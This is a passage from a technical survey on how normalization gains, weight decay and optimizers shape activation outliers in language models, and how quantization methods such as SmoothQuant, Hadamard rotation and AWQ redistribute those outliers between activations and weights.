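*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares normalization gains in models with softmax attention and models with linear attention, a variant that omits the softmax and takes less compute. It reports gains above 1 in the softmax models and below 1 in the linear ones. Qwen3-Next, which combines both kinds of attention, has gains mostly below 1, and Dong and colleagues suggest that these small gains suppress activations layer by layer. Within the Qwen3 family,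 the 0.6-billion-parameter model has larger gains than the 30-billion-parameter one. Two sizes of RetNet, a linear model, have similar gains.

The type of attention can't be the whole explanation. *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, a company blog post by Liu, Costello and Costello (2025), reports gains between 0 and 1 in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi-4, all of which use softmax attention. In Gemma 3, average gains reached about 300 in some layers and were negative in others.

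Two implementation details complicate such surveys. First, Gemma 3 also normalizes the outputs of its sublayers, where no neighbouring matrix can offset a gain. Second, some models store the gain minus 1. According to the documentation of MaxText, a library for training language models, the normalization in Qwen3-Next multiplies by 1 plus a stored value that starts at zero. A stored value of 0.3 therefore means a gain of 1.3, and a stored value of −0.5 means an ordinary gain of 0.5. A comparison of raw checkpoint values could show Qwen3-Next with values below 1 even if its actual gains were above 1.

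### Training without gains

If gains caused activation outliers, removing the gains should prevent the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tests this by comparing LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm with every gain fixed at 1. The models had six layers and about 130 million parameters, and were trained on code.

The outlier measure is the kurtosis, about zero, of the channels' root-mean-square activations. It is 1 when all channels are equally large and rises to the number of channels when a single one dominates. Outliers appeared with all three normalizations, and the version without gains had the highest kurtosis. Outliers can therefore form in the residual stream without learned gains, though gains can make existing outliers worse, as in BERT.

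Gains help training, although a pre-norm model can represent the same functions without them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, removed them from a 120-million-parameter Llama model, and the final loss rose by 0.028 at the same peak learning rate. Retuning the learning rate for the model without gains reduced this increase to 0.015, so a better learning rate could provide about half of the benefit of gains.

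Their explanation concerns speed. Let w be one column of the weight matrix and a = γw the folded column, which is what the function depends on. In a simplified problem with random inputs and a known target column a*, small gradient steps move the folded column at the rate

(γ²I + wwᵀ)(a* − a)

Without a gain, the rate is a* − a. If γ starts at 1 and w at 0, γ² never drops below 1, so the gain can only speed up learning, and the speedup increases as γ and w grow. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this initialization, the loss is lower with the gain than without it at every time after the start.

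They also gave each of the query, key and value matrices its own gain vector. This again did not expand the set of functions the model can represent, but the loss fell further. With separate gains, corresponding columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V no longer have to share a scaling factor.

### Weight decay on the gains

*Weight decay* shrinks parameters by a small fraction at every training step. Developers disagree about whether to apply it to gains. Wang and colleagues list OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen as projects whose code differs on this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that starts gains at 1 and exempts them and the biases from decay.

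Bondarenko and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small pre-norm model, both ways, using two random seeds for each. They measured activations at the output of the attention layers.

| | No decay on gains | Decay on gains |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 340 ± 47 | 88 ± 32 |
| Kurtosis | 1,777 ± 444 | 2,080 ± 1,460 |
| Perplexity | 15.84 ± 0.05 | 15.96 ± 0.03 |
| Perplexity after 8-bit rounding (W8A8) | 21.2 ± 1.9 | 39.5 ± 16.6 |

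The largest activation fell by almost three quarters, yet the model became no easier to round, so the maximum alone is a poor measure of rounding difficulty. Decay probably made the activations smaller overall and left the outliers as prominent as before, since uniform shrinkage changes neither kurtosis nor the relative rounding error.

Wang and colleagues separated gains that feed a weight matrix from gains that don't, such as those on sublayer outputs and on queries and keys. In 500-million-parameter Gemma models, weight decay lowered the loss when applied to the first kind and raised it when applied to the second. This agrees with the algebra, since a weight matrix can compensate for a smaller gain only if that gain feeds it.

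*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a case in which a small transformer learned to solve logic problems only when weight decay also applied to the normalization parameters. With decay on all parameters, a model that answered directly reached 99.7 percent accuracy on its training distribution and 92.5 percent on a different one. Without decay on the normalization parameters, it scored 49.4 and 51.5 percent, which is chance. Many large models train well without such decay, so this result does not carry over to language models in general.

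### Gains stored as offsets from one

Ordinary weight decay pulls a gain toward 0, which would switch its channel off. Writing the gain as γ = 1 + ω and applying decay to ω pulls the gain toward 1 instead.

Alibaba Cloud's announcement *Qwen3-Next* reports that some normalization weights became abnormally large in Qwen3, which normalizes queries and keys. The Qwen team therefore switched to zero-centered RMSNorm for Qwen3-Next, crediting Gemma for it, and applied decay to the normalization weights to stop unbounded growth. They present this as a stability measure and give no comparison with and without it.

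Such growth in query and key gains may affect what the model computes. If a query gain grows and the matching key gain shrinks by the same factor, attention scores stay the same, but if both grow, the scores grow too and attention becomes sharper. Decay on these gains can therefore change what the model learns. Wang and colleagues' finding that decay harms such gains doesn't directly contradict Qwen's choice, since their analysis concerns decay toward 0.

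Without decay, the offset should make no difference, because adding a constant to a parameter changes neither its gradient nor Adam's step. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trains both versions from the same seed, with decay on the matrices only, and therefore uses the 0.0015 gap in loss between them as the noise level for its other comparisons.

Rounding is a possible exception. Liu and colleagues point out that floating-point numbers are densest near zero. In bfloat16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so an update of 0.001 leaves a gain of exactly 1 unchanged but can change an offset near 0. They trained 500-million-parameter models in both forms, and the losses differed only within the noise. Decay on the offsets slightly reduced the spread of the gains in all 21 blocks.

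### What selects one scaling among equivalents

The smallest example has one gain γ and one weight w. The layer computes γwx, which fits the data only when γw = 2. Every pair with that product computes the same function and has the same loss, so the training rule determines which pair the model learns.

The chain rule gives γ · ∂L/∂γ = w · ∂L/∂w. Under gradient descent with very small steps, γ² and w² therefore change at the same rate, so γ² − w² keeps its starting value. For a full channel, the conserved quantity is γ_j² minus the sum of the squared lengths of column j in all the matrices that share the gain. Lebeurrier and colleagues cite work that derives such conserved quantities from rescaling symmetries.

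**Weight decay.** If γ and w decay at the same rate, the difference γ² − w² shrinks toward zero, and the pair ends up balanced, which gives the smallest sum of squares. If only w decays, no balance exists. The weight keeps shrinking and the gain grows to compensate. Once the gain is large, it grows roughly as the fourth root of training time, so doubling it takes about 16 times as much training. Wang and colleagues prove, for a model of noisy gradient descent, that the gains are unbounded without decay and stay bounded with it, and they connect this to stability. In the small example with a squared-error loss, the curvature of the loss in the direction of w is proportional to γ², so the loss curves more sharply in w as the gain grows.

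Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. In the idealized case every parameter moves at the same speed, so γ and w grow by equal amounts and γ − w stays constant.

| Training rule | γ | w | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from γ = 1, w = 0 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Gradient descent from γ = 3, w = 0 | 3.07 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Idealized Adam from γ = 1, w = 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
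| Weak, equal decay on γ and w, after long training | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Decay on γ − 1 much stronger than on w | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

The last row is the folded version of the layer, so strong decay on offsets pushes a model toward the canonical form that folding produces.

Real columns have thousands of small weights. With a gain of 1 and a typical weight of 0.02, an Adam step of 0.001 changes the weight by 5 percent and the gain by 0.1 percent. This helps explain why most of the gains in Qiu and colleagues' models are still near their starting value.

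*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) tracks weight and activation sizes in LLaMA models trained with different learning rates and decay strengths. Decay changed the norm of the query matrix, but the gain in front of it learned to cancel the change, so the size of the queries stayed stable. The same gain feeds the keys and values and could not also compensate for changes in W_O. The decay setting strongly affected the size of the attention output, so it did more than select among gain and weight scalings that compute the same function.

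### Adam and the choice of axes

Adam's separate treatment of each coordinate also affects where outliers appear. In a pre-norm model without gains, as in one with folded gains, the residual stream can be rotated without changing the function. Gaussian starting weights and plain gradient descent favour no axis, but Adam does, because its step sizes depend on the choice of axes. If outliers settle on individual channels in such a model, the optimizer is the most likely cause.

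He and colleagues tested this on their 130-million-parameter models without normalization gains. They compared two optimizers of this kind, AdamW and AdaFactor, with versions that apply the same rule in rotated coordinates learned during training. The rotated versions produced far smaller outliers with the same normalization layers.

The effect also appears in a model with ordinary gains. In OPT-125m, replacing AdamW with SOAP, its rotated counterpart, lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Making AdamW less adaptive, by raising the constant in the denominator of its step, lowered kurtosis only to 43.6. Architecture also matters. A block that He and colleagues designed without the standard normalization layers had a kurtosis of 12.0 under AdamW and 1.2 under SOAP. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm layers and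 per-coordinate step sizes.

### Gains and norms as a record of training

No test of outputs could distinguish the five layers in the table above, but their gains differ. Someone who knew the possible training rules could work out from γ and w which rule produced each layer. A statistic can therefore reflect how training went without carrying fixed information about the function.

He and colleagues' models without gains are the cleanest test of this idea. Rotating the stream changes the channel kurtosis of such a model but not its function. Yet kurtosis differed clearly between runs with AdamW and runs with rotated optimizers, even though only the optimizer had changed. The LLaMA runs also support this idea, since the gain and the query norm both varied with weight decay while the size of the queries stayed about the same.

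Inferring a training recipe from a finished model's gains is much less reliable than predicting the gains from the recipe. Liu and colleagues guessed from the small gains in Llama, Phi and OLMo that their developers had applied weight decay to the gains. A published OLMo 2 configuration file supports the guess for that model, but they did not know the recipes of the others. Small gains can also occur in a residual sink or in a channel with long weight columns. Telling these causes apart requires knowing the architecture, the starting values and the optimizer.

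The norm of a weight matrix can also help predict what will happen if a checkpoint is trained further. When a matrix feeds straight into a normalization, its overall size does not affect the output, but halving it doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) describes how weight decay keeps shrinking such matrices with almost no effect on the function, and links this to sudden spikes in the loss. Stronger decay made spikes more frequent in all five normalization schemes it examines, even though the output of a real transformer is only approximately independent of the size of these matrices.

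Weight decay and folding can both erase the record. Applying the same weight decay to γ and w shrinks the starting difference between γ² and w² exponentially. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks the parameters by 0.01 percent, and the difference halves about every 3,500 steps if the gradient steps leave it unchanged. Folding erases the division between gain and column immediately. A folded layer has γ = 1 and w = 2 whichever row of the table it came from, so anyone studying how a model was trained should measure the checkpoint before folding it.

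## Quantization experiments that move outliers from activations into weights

Rescaling a channel leaves a network's output unchanged only at full precision. Rounding weights and activations to a few levels makes two sets of weights that computed the same function give different outputs, and one can be far worse than the other. Accuracy after plain rounding therefore depends on the particular set of weights, which makes quantization a test of where a model's outliers sit.

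In the earlier two-channel example, the input is (100, 1), the rows of W are (0.1, 2) and (0.3, −1), and the exact output is (12, 29). With one shared 4-bit scale, the levels are 14.3 apart, so the input rounds to (100, 0) and the output becomes (10, 30). If we first divide channel 1 by 10 and multiply its column of W by 10, the levels are only 1.43 apart. The input (10, 1) then rounds to (10, 1.43), the output is (12.9, 28.6), and the error is less than half as large. Rounding the weights adds more error, especially when one column is large. Migration methods differ mainly in how they divide the error between activations and weights.

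### Cross-layer equalization

Migration began with image classifiers, where it moved magnitude between two weight matrices rather than from activations to weights. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) aimed to run trained networks at 8 bits without retraining them or using any data. Their hard case was MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. Krishnamoorthi had found that 8-bit rounding cut its ImageNet accuracy from 70.9 to 0.1 percent.

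The cause was that some rows of a matrix had much larger weights than others. If one row has weights up to 128 and another has none above 0.5, a shared 8-bit scale spaces the levels about 1 apart, so the whole second row rounds to zero. A separate scale for each row fixes this, but not all hardware supported it.

Nagel and colleagues used the ReLU symmetry instead. Let r₁ be the range of the weights in row i of one layer and r₂ the range in column i of the next. They divide the row by s_i and multiply the column by s_i, and the choice

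s_i = √(r₁r₂) / r₂ = √(r₁/r₂)

gives both the range √(r₁r₂). In a deeper network they repeat this for each pair of neighbouring layers until the factors settle.

*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) reports that equalization brought the accuracy of 8-bit MobileNetV2 to 69.9 percent, against 71.7 percent at full precision. A further step raised it to 70.9 percent, slightly more than separate scales per channel achieved. This step offsets a side effect of equalization, which enlarges a channel's hidden activations when it divides the bias by an s_i below 1. Nagel and colleagues subtract a constant c from such a channel before the ReLU and add W₂c to the next layer's bias, where W₂ is that layer's weight matrix. This is exact only for inputs that keep the channel's value above c. They therefore set c three standard deviations below the channel's mean, which covers 99.87 percent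 of inputs if the values follow a normal distribution.

Equalizing two layers matches each channel's range across the layers, but ranges can still differ between channels. A channel with a large product r₁r₂ ends up with a wider range than its neighbours in both matrices. The same happens when one of the two tensors holds activations.

### Moving LayerNorm gains out of BERT's activations

Wei and colleagues' method, gamma migration, folds BERT's LayerNorm gains into the next weight matrices and keeps a copy on the shortcut. It requires no data or tuning.

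Wei and colleagues measured the effect by computing the cosine similarity between each tensor and its 6-bit version. The table gives the range of similarities across BERT's 12 blocks for the output of the LayerNorm after attention and for the weights that multiply that output.

| Tensor | Gain in the LayerNorm | Gain in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 93.3–98.6% | 98.7–99.4% |
| Weights | 99.95% | 99.90–99.95% |

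The size of the change is hard to see in percentages this close to 100. Ignoring any change in overall length, a similarity of 93.3 percent means a squared error of about 13 percent, and 99 percent means about 2 percent. In the worst blocks, the squared error of the weights doubled, but only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

The weights were affected only slightly because the gain caused only part of the activation outlier. Suppose a channel's normalized value is 10 times as large as in other channels and its gain is 6 times as large. The activation is then 60 times as large, and folding the gain into the weights reduces it to 10 times. The corresponding weight column, which was of ordinary size, becomes 6 times as large as its neighbours. If that column had already been 10 times as large, folding would have recreated the 60-fold outlier in the weights.

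An activation outlier of 10 remains in this example, and the full method also clips extreme values. With both steps, Wei and colleagues brought 6-bit BERT to its full-precision accuracy without retraining. The method did not work on the largest language models of the time.

### SmoothQuant

Xiao and colleagues choose the factors from measured activations instead. As before, let a_j be the largest |x_j| over a sample of text and b_j the largest weight in column j, ignoring signs. Dividing channel j by s_j = a_j would make every activation maximum 1 and leave all the unevenness in the weights. Choosing s_j = 1/b_j would make every weight maximum 1 and leave the unevenness in the activations. SmoothQuant takes a weighted geometric mean of these two choices:

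s_j = a_j^α · (1/b_j)^(1−α) = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

After rescaling, the maxima are

activations: a_j / s_j = (a_j b_j)^(1−α)

weights: s_j b_j = (a_j b_j)^α

Their product is still a_j b_j. At α = 1/2 both equal √(a_j b_j), and the formula becomes the cross-layer rule with an activation range in place of the first layer's weight range.

For an outlier channel with a = 64 and b = 0.25, s is √(64/0.25) = 16. The activation maximum falls from 64 to 4 and the weight maximum rises from 0.25 to 4. An ordinary channel with a = 1 and b = 0.25 gets s = 2, and both its maxima become 0.5. The outlier channel, once 64 times as large as the ordinary one in the activations and equal to it in the weights, is now 8 times as large in both. Other values of α divide the same factor of 64 differently:

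| α | Activation maxima (outlier, ordinary) | Ratio | Weight maxima (outlier, ordinary) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 0.25 | 64 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4, 0.5 | 8 | 4, 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2, 0.71 | 2.8 | 8, 0.35 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 16, 0.25 | 64 |

With 8 bits there are 127 levels on each side of zero, so a ratio of 8 leaves the ordinary channel about 16 of them, and a ratio of 64 leaves it only 2.

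### Results on OPT and other early models

OPT-66B is a language model that Meta released in 2022. Quantizing its activations to 8 bits with one scale per token cut its average accuracy on four tests from 69.5 to 32.9 percent. In a simulation with a separate scale for each activation channel, accuracy was 69.4 percent. Differences between channels therefore caused nearly all the loss in accuracy, and per-channel rescaling can reduce those differences.

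Xiao and colleagues measured the factors on 512 random sentences, folded them into the model once and used the same rescaled model for every test. On OPT-175B, with 8-bit weights and activations, they found:

| Method | Average accuracy, seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding (16-bit) | 66.9% | 10.99 |
| Plain rounding | 35.5% | 93,080 |
| Gamma migration with clipping | 36.0% | 96,151 |
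| LLM.int8(), which keeps outliers at 16 bits | 66.7% | 11.10 |
| SmoothQuant, one activation scale per token | 66.5% | 11.11 |
| SmoothQuant, one fixed scale per tensor | 66.8% | 11.17 |

LLM.int8() was as accurate as SmoothQuant but usually ran slower than the unquantized 16-bit model. SmoothQuant ran up to 1.56 times faster than that model and used about half the memory.

On OPT-175B, accuracy held only for α between about 0.4 and 0.6. Below that range the activations were too uneven to round well, and above it the weights were too uneven. GLM-130B, in which about 30 percent of activations are outliers, needed an α of 0.75. But a high α is not necessarily a sign of severe outliers. Later runs used 0.8 for Mistral-7B and 0.85 to 0.9 for Llama-2, although Xiao and colleagues describe the outliers in the first Llama models as milder than OPT's.

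### Shifts and learned scales

A scale factor does little for a channel whose values all lie on one side of zero. Jokar describes Outlier Suppression+, a 2023 method that first subtracts the midpoint of each channel's range,

z_j = (max x_j + min x_j) / 2

and adds Wz to the next layer's bias. A channel that runs from −60 to 0 then runs from −30 to 30. Its largest activation has halved and its column of W has not changed. A shift can thus lower the product of the two maxima, which no rescaling can do.

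OmniQuant (2024) replaces the formula for s_j with gradient descent. It trains every scale and shift, one block at a time, to reduce the error of the rounded block, and also learns where to clip the weights. SmoothQuant+ (2023) keeps the formula but rounds only the weights, to 4 bits, and picks the α that gives the lowest loss for the whole model. In all these methods, the scales and shifts fold into neighbouring parameters, so they add no computation when the model runs.

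### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The OPT results date from 2022 and 2023, and 8-bit rounding is no longer the hard case. Jokar's survey finds that scaling by itself is competitive down to about 6 bits when both weights and activations are quantized, or 4 bits when only weights are. In newer 4-bit methods, scaling is usually one of several steps.

Khaki, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VR-SparseQuant*, use SmoothQuant's formula with α = 0.5 before rounding to 4-bit floating point. This format can represent the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale that a small block of values shares. Their own contribution is to write each block of activations as the sum of two sparse 4-bit pieces, so that the second piece can correct rounding errors in the first. They measured perplexity on Qwen3.5-4B with blocks of 32:

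| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No rounding | 8.05 |
| 4-bit weights and activations, plain rounding | 8.86 |
| Two sparse pieces | 8.58 |
| Two sparse pieces after smoothing | 8.53 |

Smoothing accounts for at most 0.05, since Khaki and colleagues also recalibrated the ratio between the two scales for the last row. Small blocks are a likely reason for the small gain, because an outlier spoils the scale for only 31 other values. In the OPT experiments, it spoiled the scale for a whole token or tensor.

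### Why migration stops being enough at W4A4

With 4 bits there are 7 levels on each side of zero, compared with 127 for 8 bits. In the worked example at α = 0.5, the outlier channel has a maximum of 4 in both the activations and the weights, so the levels are 0.57 apart. The ordinary channel never exceeds 0.5, so each of its values rounds to −0.57, 0 or 0.57. A larger α would reduce the rounding error in the activations but increase it in the weights, and a smaller α would do the opposite.

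Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rotated Runtime Smooth*, add two causes of failure. First, factors measured on sample text may not suit the text the model later receives. Second, some outliers are spikes in only a few tokens. A spike gives its channel a large factor, which shrinks the channel's values for every other token until they round to zero.

They tested these explanations on Llama-3-8B, whose perplexity without rounding is 6.13. Plain W4A4 rounding raised it to about 900, and SmoothQuant to about 800. Recomputing the factors for each input while still moving them into the weights left the model unusable. Perplexity was only 10.5 when they left the weights unchanged, divided each channel by its current maximum, and multiplied the factor back in after applying the weights. Moving the outliers into the weights was thus a large part of the problem. But a separate factor for every channel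 prevents fast multiplication, so the practical version sorts the channels by size and uses one factor for each group of 128.

### The down projection

W_down is the hardest matrix to quantize. According to Jokar, its inputs contain outliers about a thousand times the median magnitude. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, found that in Llama-2-7B such massive values occur almost exclusively in these inputs, and only in a few tokens. The largest, above 1,000, were in the second and the second-to-last of the model's 32 blocks.

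Suppose one channel reaches 1,000 for a single token and about 1 for all others, its neighbours always stay near 1, and every column has a largest weight of 0.1. With α = 0.5 the spiking channel gets a factor of 100 and its neighbours get 3.2. The results are as follows:

| | Spiking channel | Neighbouring channel |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the spiking token | 10 | 0.32 |
| Activation in other tokens | 0.01 | 0.32 |
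| Largest weight | 10 | 0.32 |

In the spiking token, the neighbours round to zero. In every other token, the spiking channel rounds to zero, although it contributed as much to the output as any neighbour. The weight levels are now 1.4 apart in any row whose largest weight is in the spiking column, so the other weights in that row round to zero for every token.

Jokar reports that smoothing made this layer worse in the experiments for DuQuant, a 2024 method, and that OmniQuant excludes the layer from its learned scaling.

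### What rotation adds

Jokar measured how much a rotation flattens the inputs to the query matrix in layer 17 of TinyLlama-1.1B, over 3,072 tokens. A randomized Hadamard rotation cut the crest factor (the largest value divided by the root-mean-square value) from 28 to 5, equivalent to about 2.5 extra bits of precision. On the same layer, SmoothQuant's rule lowered the activations and raised the weights so that their maxima in each channel matched. These results come from one layer of a small model, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much accuracy rotation saves.

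Rotation almost certainly does much better than scaling alone at W4A4, based on whole-model comparisons. For Llama-2-7B, Jokar combines results from two papers that agree within 1.5 percent on the methods they share. Perplexity is 5.47 without rounding and 83.12 with SmoothQuant. Methods from five other families, including the fixed rotation QuaRot and the learned rotation SpinQuant, score between 5.78 and 6.19. The numbers come from papers that propose some of the best-scoring methods, so small differences between those methods are weak evidence of which is better, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gap between 83 and 6. Atom, another of the five, scores in this range without rotation by sorting the channels and keeping the 128 largest at 8 bits.

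Yi and colleagues compared the approaches on ten models under the same setup. The table shows W4A4 perplexity for six of those models. The last column shows the results of applying their runtime scaling after a rotation.

| Model | No rounding | SmoothQuant | QuaRot | Rotation, then runtime scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5.00 | 34.50 | 5.39 | 5.36 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.30 | about 100 | 3.85 | 3.86 |
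| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 | about 800 | 8.38 | 8.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.80 | about 500 | 57.33 | 6.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.81 | about 200 | 6.26 | 5.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.94 | 76.25 | 6.38 | 6.31 |

Rotation requires some extra computation at inference that scaling avoids. The input to W_down is an elementwise product, which preserves a per-channel scaling of W_up's output but not a rotation of it. QuaRot therefore has to compute a Hadamard transform for every token just before W_down, although it folds the rotation of the residual stream into the weights.

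### Where rotation fails

Llama-3-70B is the exception in the table. QuaRot's perplexity on that model is 57.33, and it was about 100 even when Yi and colleagues left the weights at 16 bits, so the problem comes from the activations. They found a similar distribution of outliers in Llama-3.1-70B, where QuaRot's perplexity is 6.26. The size of the outliers therefore doesn't explain the failure by itself, and Yi and colleagues conclude that some models are more sensitive to outliers than others.

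Czakó and colleagues passed 128 tokens through Llama-2-7B, rounded each layer's weights and activations to 4 bits, and compared the layer's output with the output without rounding. Rotation usually gave a smaller error than scaling with α = 0.5. In some attention-output and gate matrices, scaling was worse than plain rounding until they raised α to about 0.7. But in the down projections of the second and second-to-last blocks, where the massive values occur, rotation was worse than plain rounding.

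Their explanation starts from what a Hadamard rotation does to a token with a few outliers o_i among d channels. Each rotated entry contains every outlier divided by √d, with a plus or minus sign. In some entries all the signs agree, so the largest rotated value is about

(|o₁| + |o₂| + …) / √d

plus a small contribution from the ordinary channels. If the outliers are large enough, dividing by √d isn't sufficient.

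A single outlier shows why the result can be worse than no rotation. Take a token with one value of 1,000 and 11,007 values of about 0.1, which matches the width of this layer. With plain 4-bit rounding, the levels are 143 apart, so the outlier is exact and everything else becomes zero. After rotation, every entry is about 9.5 in size, give or take 0.1, and the largest is about 9.9. The next level down is 8.5, so nearly every entry rounds to 9.9 or −9.9. Undoing the rotation turns the outlier into about 1,041, a 4 percent error that plain rounding avoids, and still loses almost all of the other values. If the ordinary values were about 1 instead of 0.1, the rotated entries would spread over several levels, and rotation would cut the squared error by roughly two thirds.

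### Combining scaling with rotation

Scaling first can make massive values small enough for a rotation to handle. Czakó and colleagues apply SmoothQuant's rule with α = 0.5 and then rotate both the activations and the enlarged weight columns. The largest activation in an outlier token becomes about

√(|o₁| b₁ / d) + √(|o₂| b₂ / d) + …

where b_i is the largest weight in the outlier's column. The weights take over part of each outlier, and the rotation spreads that part over all the channels too. This gave the smallest error in most layers they tested. It also made the weights slightly harder to round than rotation alone did, so Czakó and colleagues recommend it only for down projections. They measured the error of single layers in one model, not perplexity, so the benefit to a whole model remains untested in their work.

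The runtime scaling of Yi and colleagues works in the opposite order and puts nothing into the weights. Rotation first spreads each spike evenly across its token's channels, so no single channel needs an extreme factor. Scaling then removes the remaining differences between channels. Compared with QuaRot, this lowered perplexity from 57.33 to 6.66 on Llama-3-70B, by less than 0.3 on most of the other models, and not at all on Llama-2-70B.

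Several other methods carry a scale alongside their rotation. DuQuant smooths the activations, rotates them in blocks, redistributes the channels so that each block gets a similar share of the outliers, and rotates again. OSTQuant and ParoQuant learn the scales and rotations together. QuIP, a 2023 method for rounding weights to as few as 2 bits, multiplies each column by

(‖x_j‖ / ‖w_j‖)^(1/2)

before rotating, where w_j is column j and x_j holds channel j's activations. This is SmoothQuant's rule at α = 1/2 with lengths in place of maxima.

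There is also a theoretical reason to keep some scaling. Jokar recounts a result by Federici and colleagues that the signal-to-noise ratio after rounding depends on how evenly the values spread and on how well the main directions of the weights and activations align. Rotation can improve only the spread, because it turns both sets of directions together. Changing the alignment requires stretching some directions more than others, but stretching alone can increase the error. In one experiment that Jokar cites, a stretch fitted to the data raised a query layer's error from 170 to 213 with 4-bit integers, because it enlarged individual coordinates. The method therefore combines the stretch with a Hadamard rotation.

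### Rotation and 4-bit floating point

Newer number formats weaken the case for rotating all channels together. In MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, each block of 32 values shares a power-of-two scale. Jokar reports that rotating all channels together does badly in this format, while rotating within each block helps, and notes that no published account explains the difference. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and finer scales. Nvidia rounds both weights and activations to NVFP4 in its 4-bit release of Llama-3.3-70B and does not mention rotation.

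Released models are quantized in different ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking store most of their weights in 4 bits without scaling or rotation. Both keep sensitive matrices, such as those in attention, at higher precision, and Moonshot also simulated the rounding during training so that Kimi's weights could adapt to it. DeepSeek also simulated rounding when training one 4-bit activation path, and it rotates the activations on that path. Meta released one model in two versions, both with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations in the transformer blocks. The version rounded after training uses learned rotations, while the version trained with rounding uses none.

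## Quantization experiments that enlarge weights fed by large activations

SmoothQuant shrinks activations, which requires enlarging some weight columns. In AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, enlarging much the same columns is the aim. AWQ rounds only the weights, usually to 3 or 4 bits, and leaves the activations at 16 bits. Activation outliers then cause no rounding error of their own, but they amplify the rounding errors of the weights they multiply.

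### Which channels to keep exact

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, began with an experiment that involved no rescaling. They rounded OPT models to 3 bits, with one scale for every 128 weights, but kept a few input channels of each matrix at 16 bits. They picked those channels by the size of their activations, by the norm of their weights, or at random. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text with 1 percent of channels kept exact:

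| Model | No rounding | All channels rounded | 1% kept, by activation size | 1% kept, by weight norm | 1% kept, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

In OPT-6.7B, choosing channels by activation size removed 96 percent of the damage from rounding, compared with 9 percent when choosing by weight norm. Choosing only 0.1 percent of the channels by activation size still lowered perplexity to 11.58. In OPT-13B, choosing by weight norm did worse than choosing at random.

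Lin and colleagues suspect that large activations carry more important features, but the arithmetic of rounding is enough to explain the result. Let E be the rounding error in W. If the channels are uncorrelated, the mean squared error in the layer's output is

Σ_j mean(x_j²) · ‖column j of E‖²

*QAM-W* (Sharma and Dobek, 2026) gives the general version, tr(EHEᵀ), where H is again the average of xxᵀ. When many columns share a scale, each column of E has about the same length, regardless of the size of the weights in that column. A channel's share of the output error therefore depends almost entirely on its activations.

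So a weight's magnitude is a poor guide to how much harm rounding it will do. But the experiment doesn't show that channels with large activations matter more to the function. If we divided each channel by its typical activation size and multiplied the corresponding weights by the same factor before rounding, the model would compute the same function, but all its activations would be about equally large. Ranking channels by activation size would then no longer identify which ones to protect. Which 1 percent of channels needs protection therefore depends on how the model is parameterized as well as on the function it computes.

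Weights do contain some information about which channels need protection, but the channels that need it tend to have small weights. In *SINQ*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2025) found that columns with large inputs tend to have small weights in Qwen, Phi and Llama models. In a single layer they trained with Adam, the spread of a column's weights was inversely proportional to the square root of its input scale. A ranking by weight norm would then favour the channels whose rounding errors matter least, which may be why it did so badly in OPT-13B.

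Muller and colleagues use this pattern to choose column scales without activation data. Their method alternately evens out the spread of the rows and of the columns, and stores a scale for each row and column. At 4 bits, it lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B from 18.74 to 17.14, compared with 16.67 for the unquantized model.

### Why a larger weight has a smaller error

Keeping 1 percent of the channels at 16 bits is awkward for hardware because each matrix then mixes two number formats. Lin and colleagues instead multiply the columns they want to protect by a factor s > 1, divide the matching activations by s, and round all the weights.

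Take one weight w with activation x, in a group whose levels are Δ apart. Rounding changes the product wx by

Δ · r · x

where r is the distance from w/Δ to the nearest whole number. After rescaling, with a possibly different spacing Δ′, the error is

Δ′ · r′ · x/s

The derivation rests on three assumptions:

1. The average of r does not change. Lin and colleagues take r to be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.5, so its average is about 0.25 before and after.
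2. The activations and the spacing have no rounding error, because both stay at 16 bits.
3. Enlarging one weight usually leaves the largest weight in its group unchanged, so Δ′ ≈ Δ.

From the first two assumptions, the ratio of the new expected error to the old one is

(Δ′/Δ) · (1/s)

and the third reduces it to 1/s.

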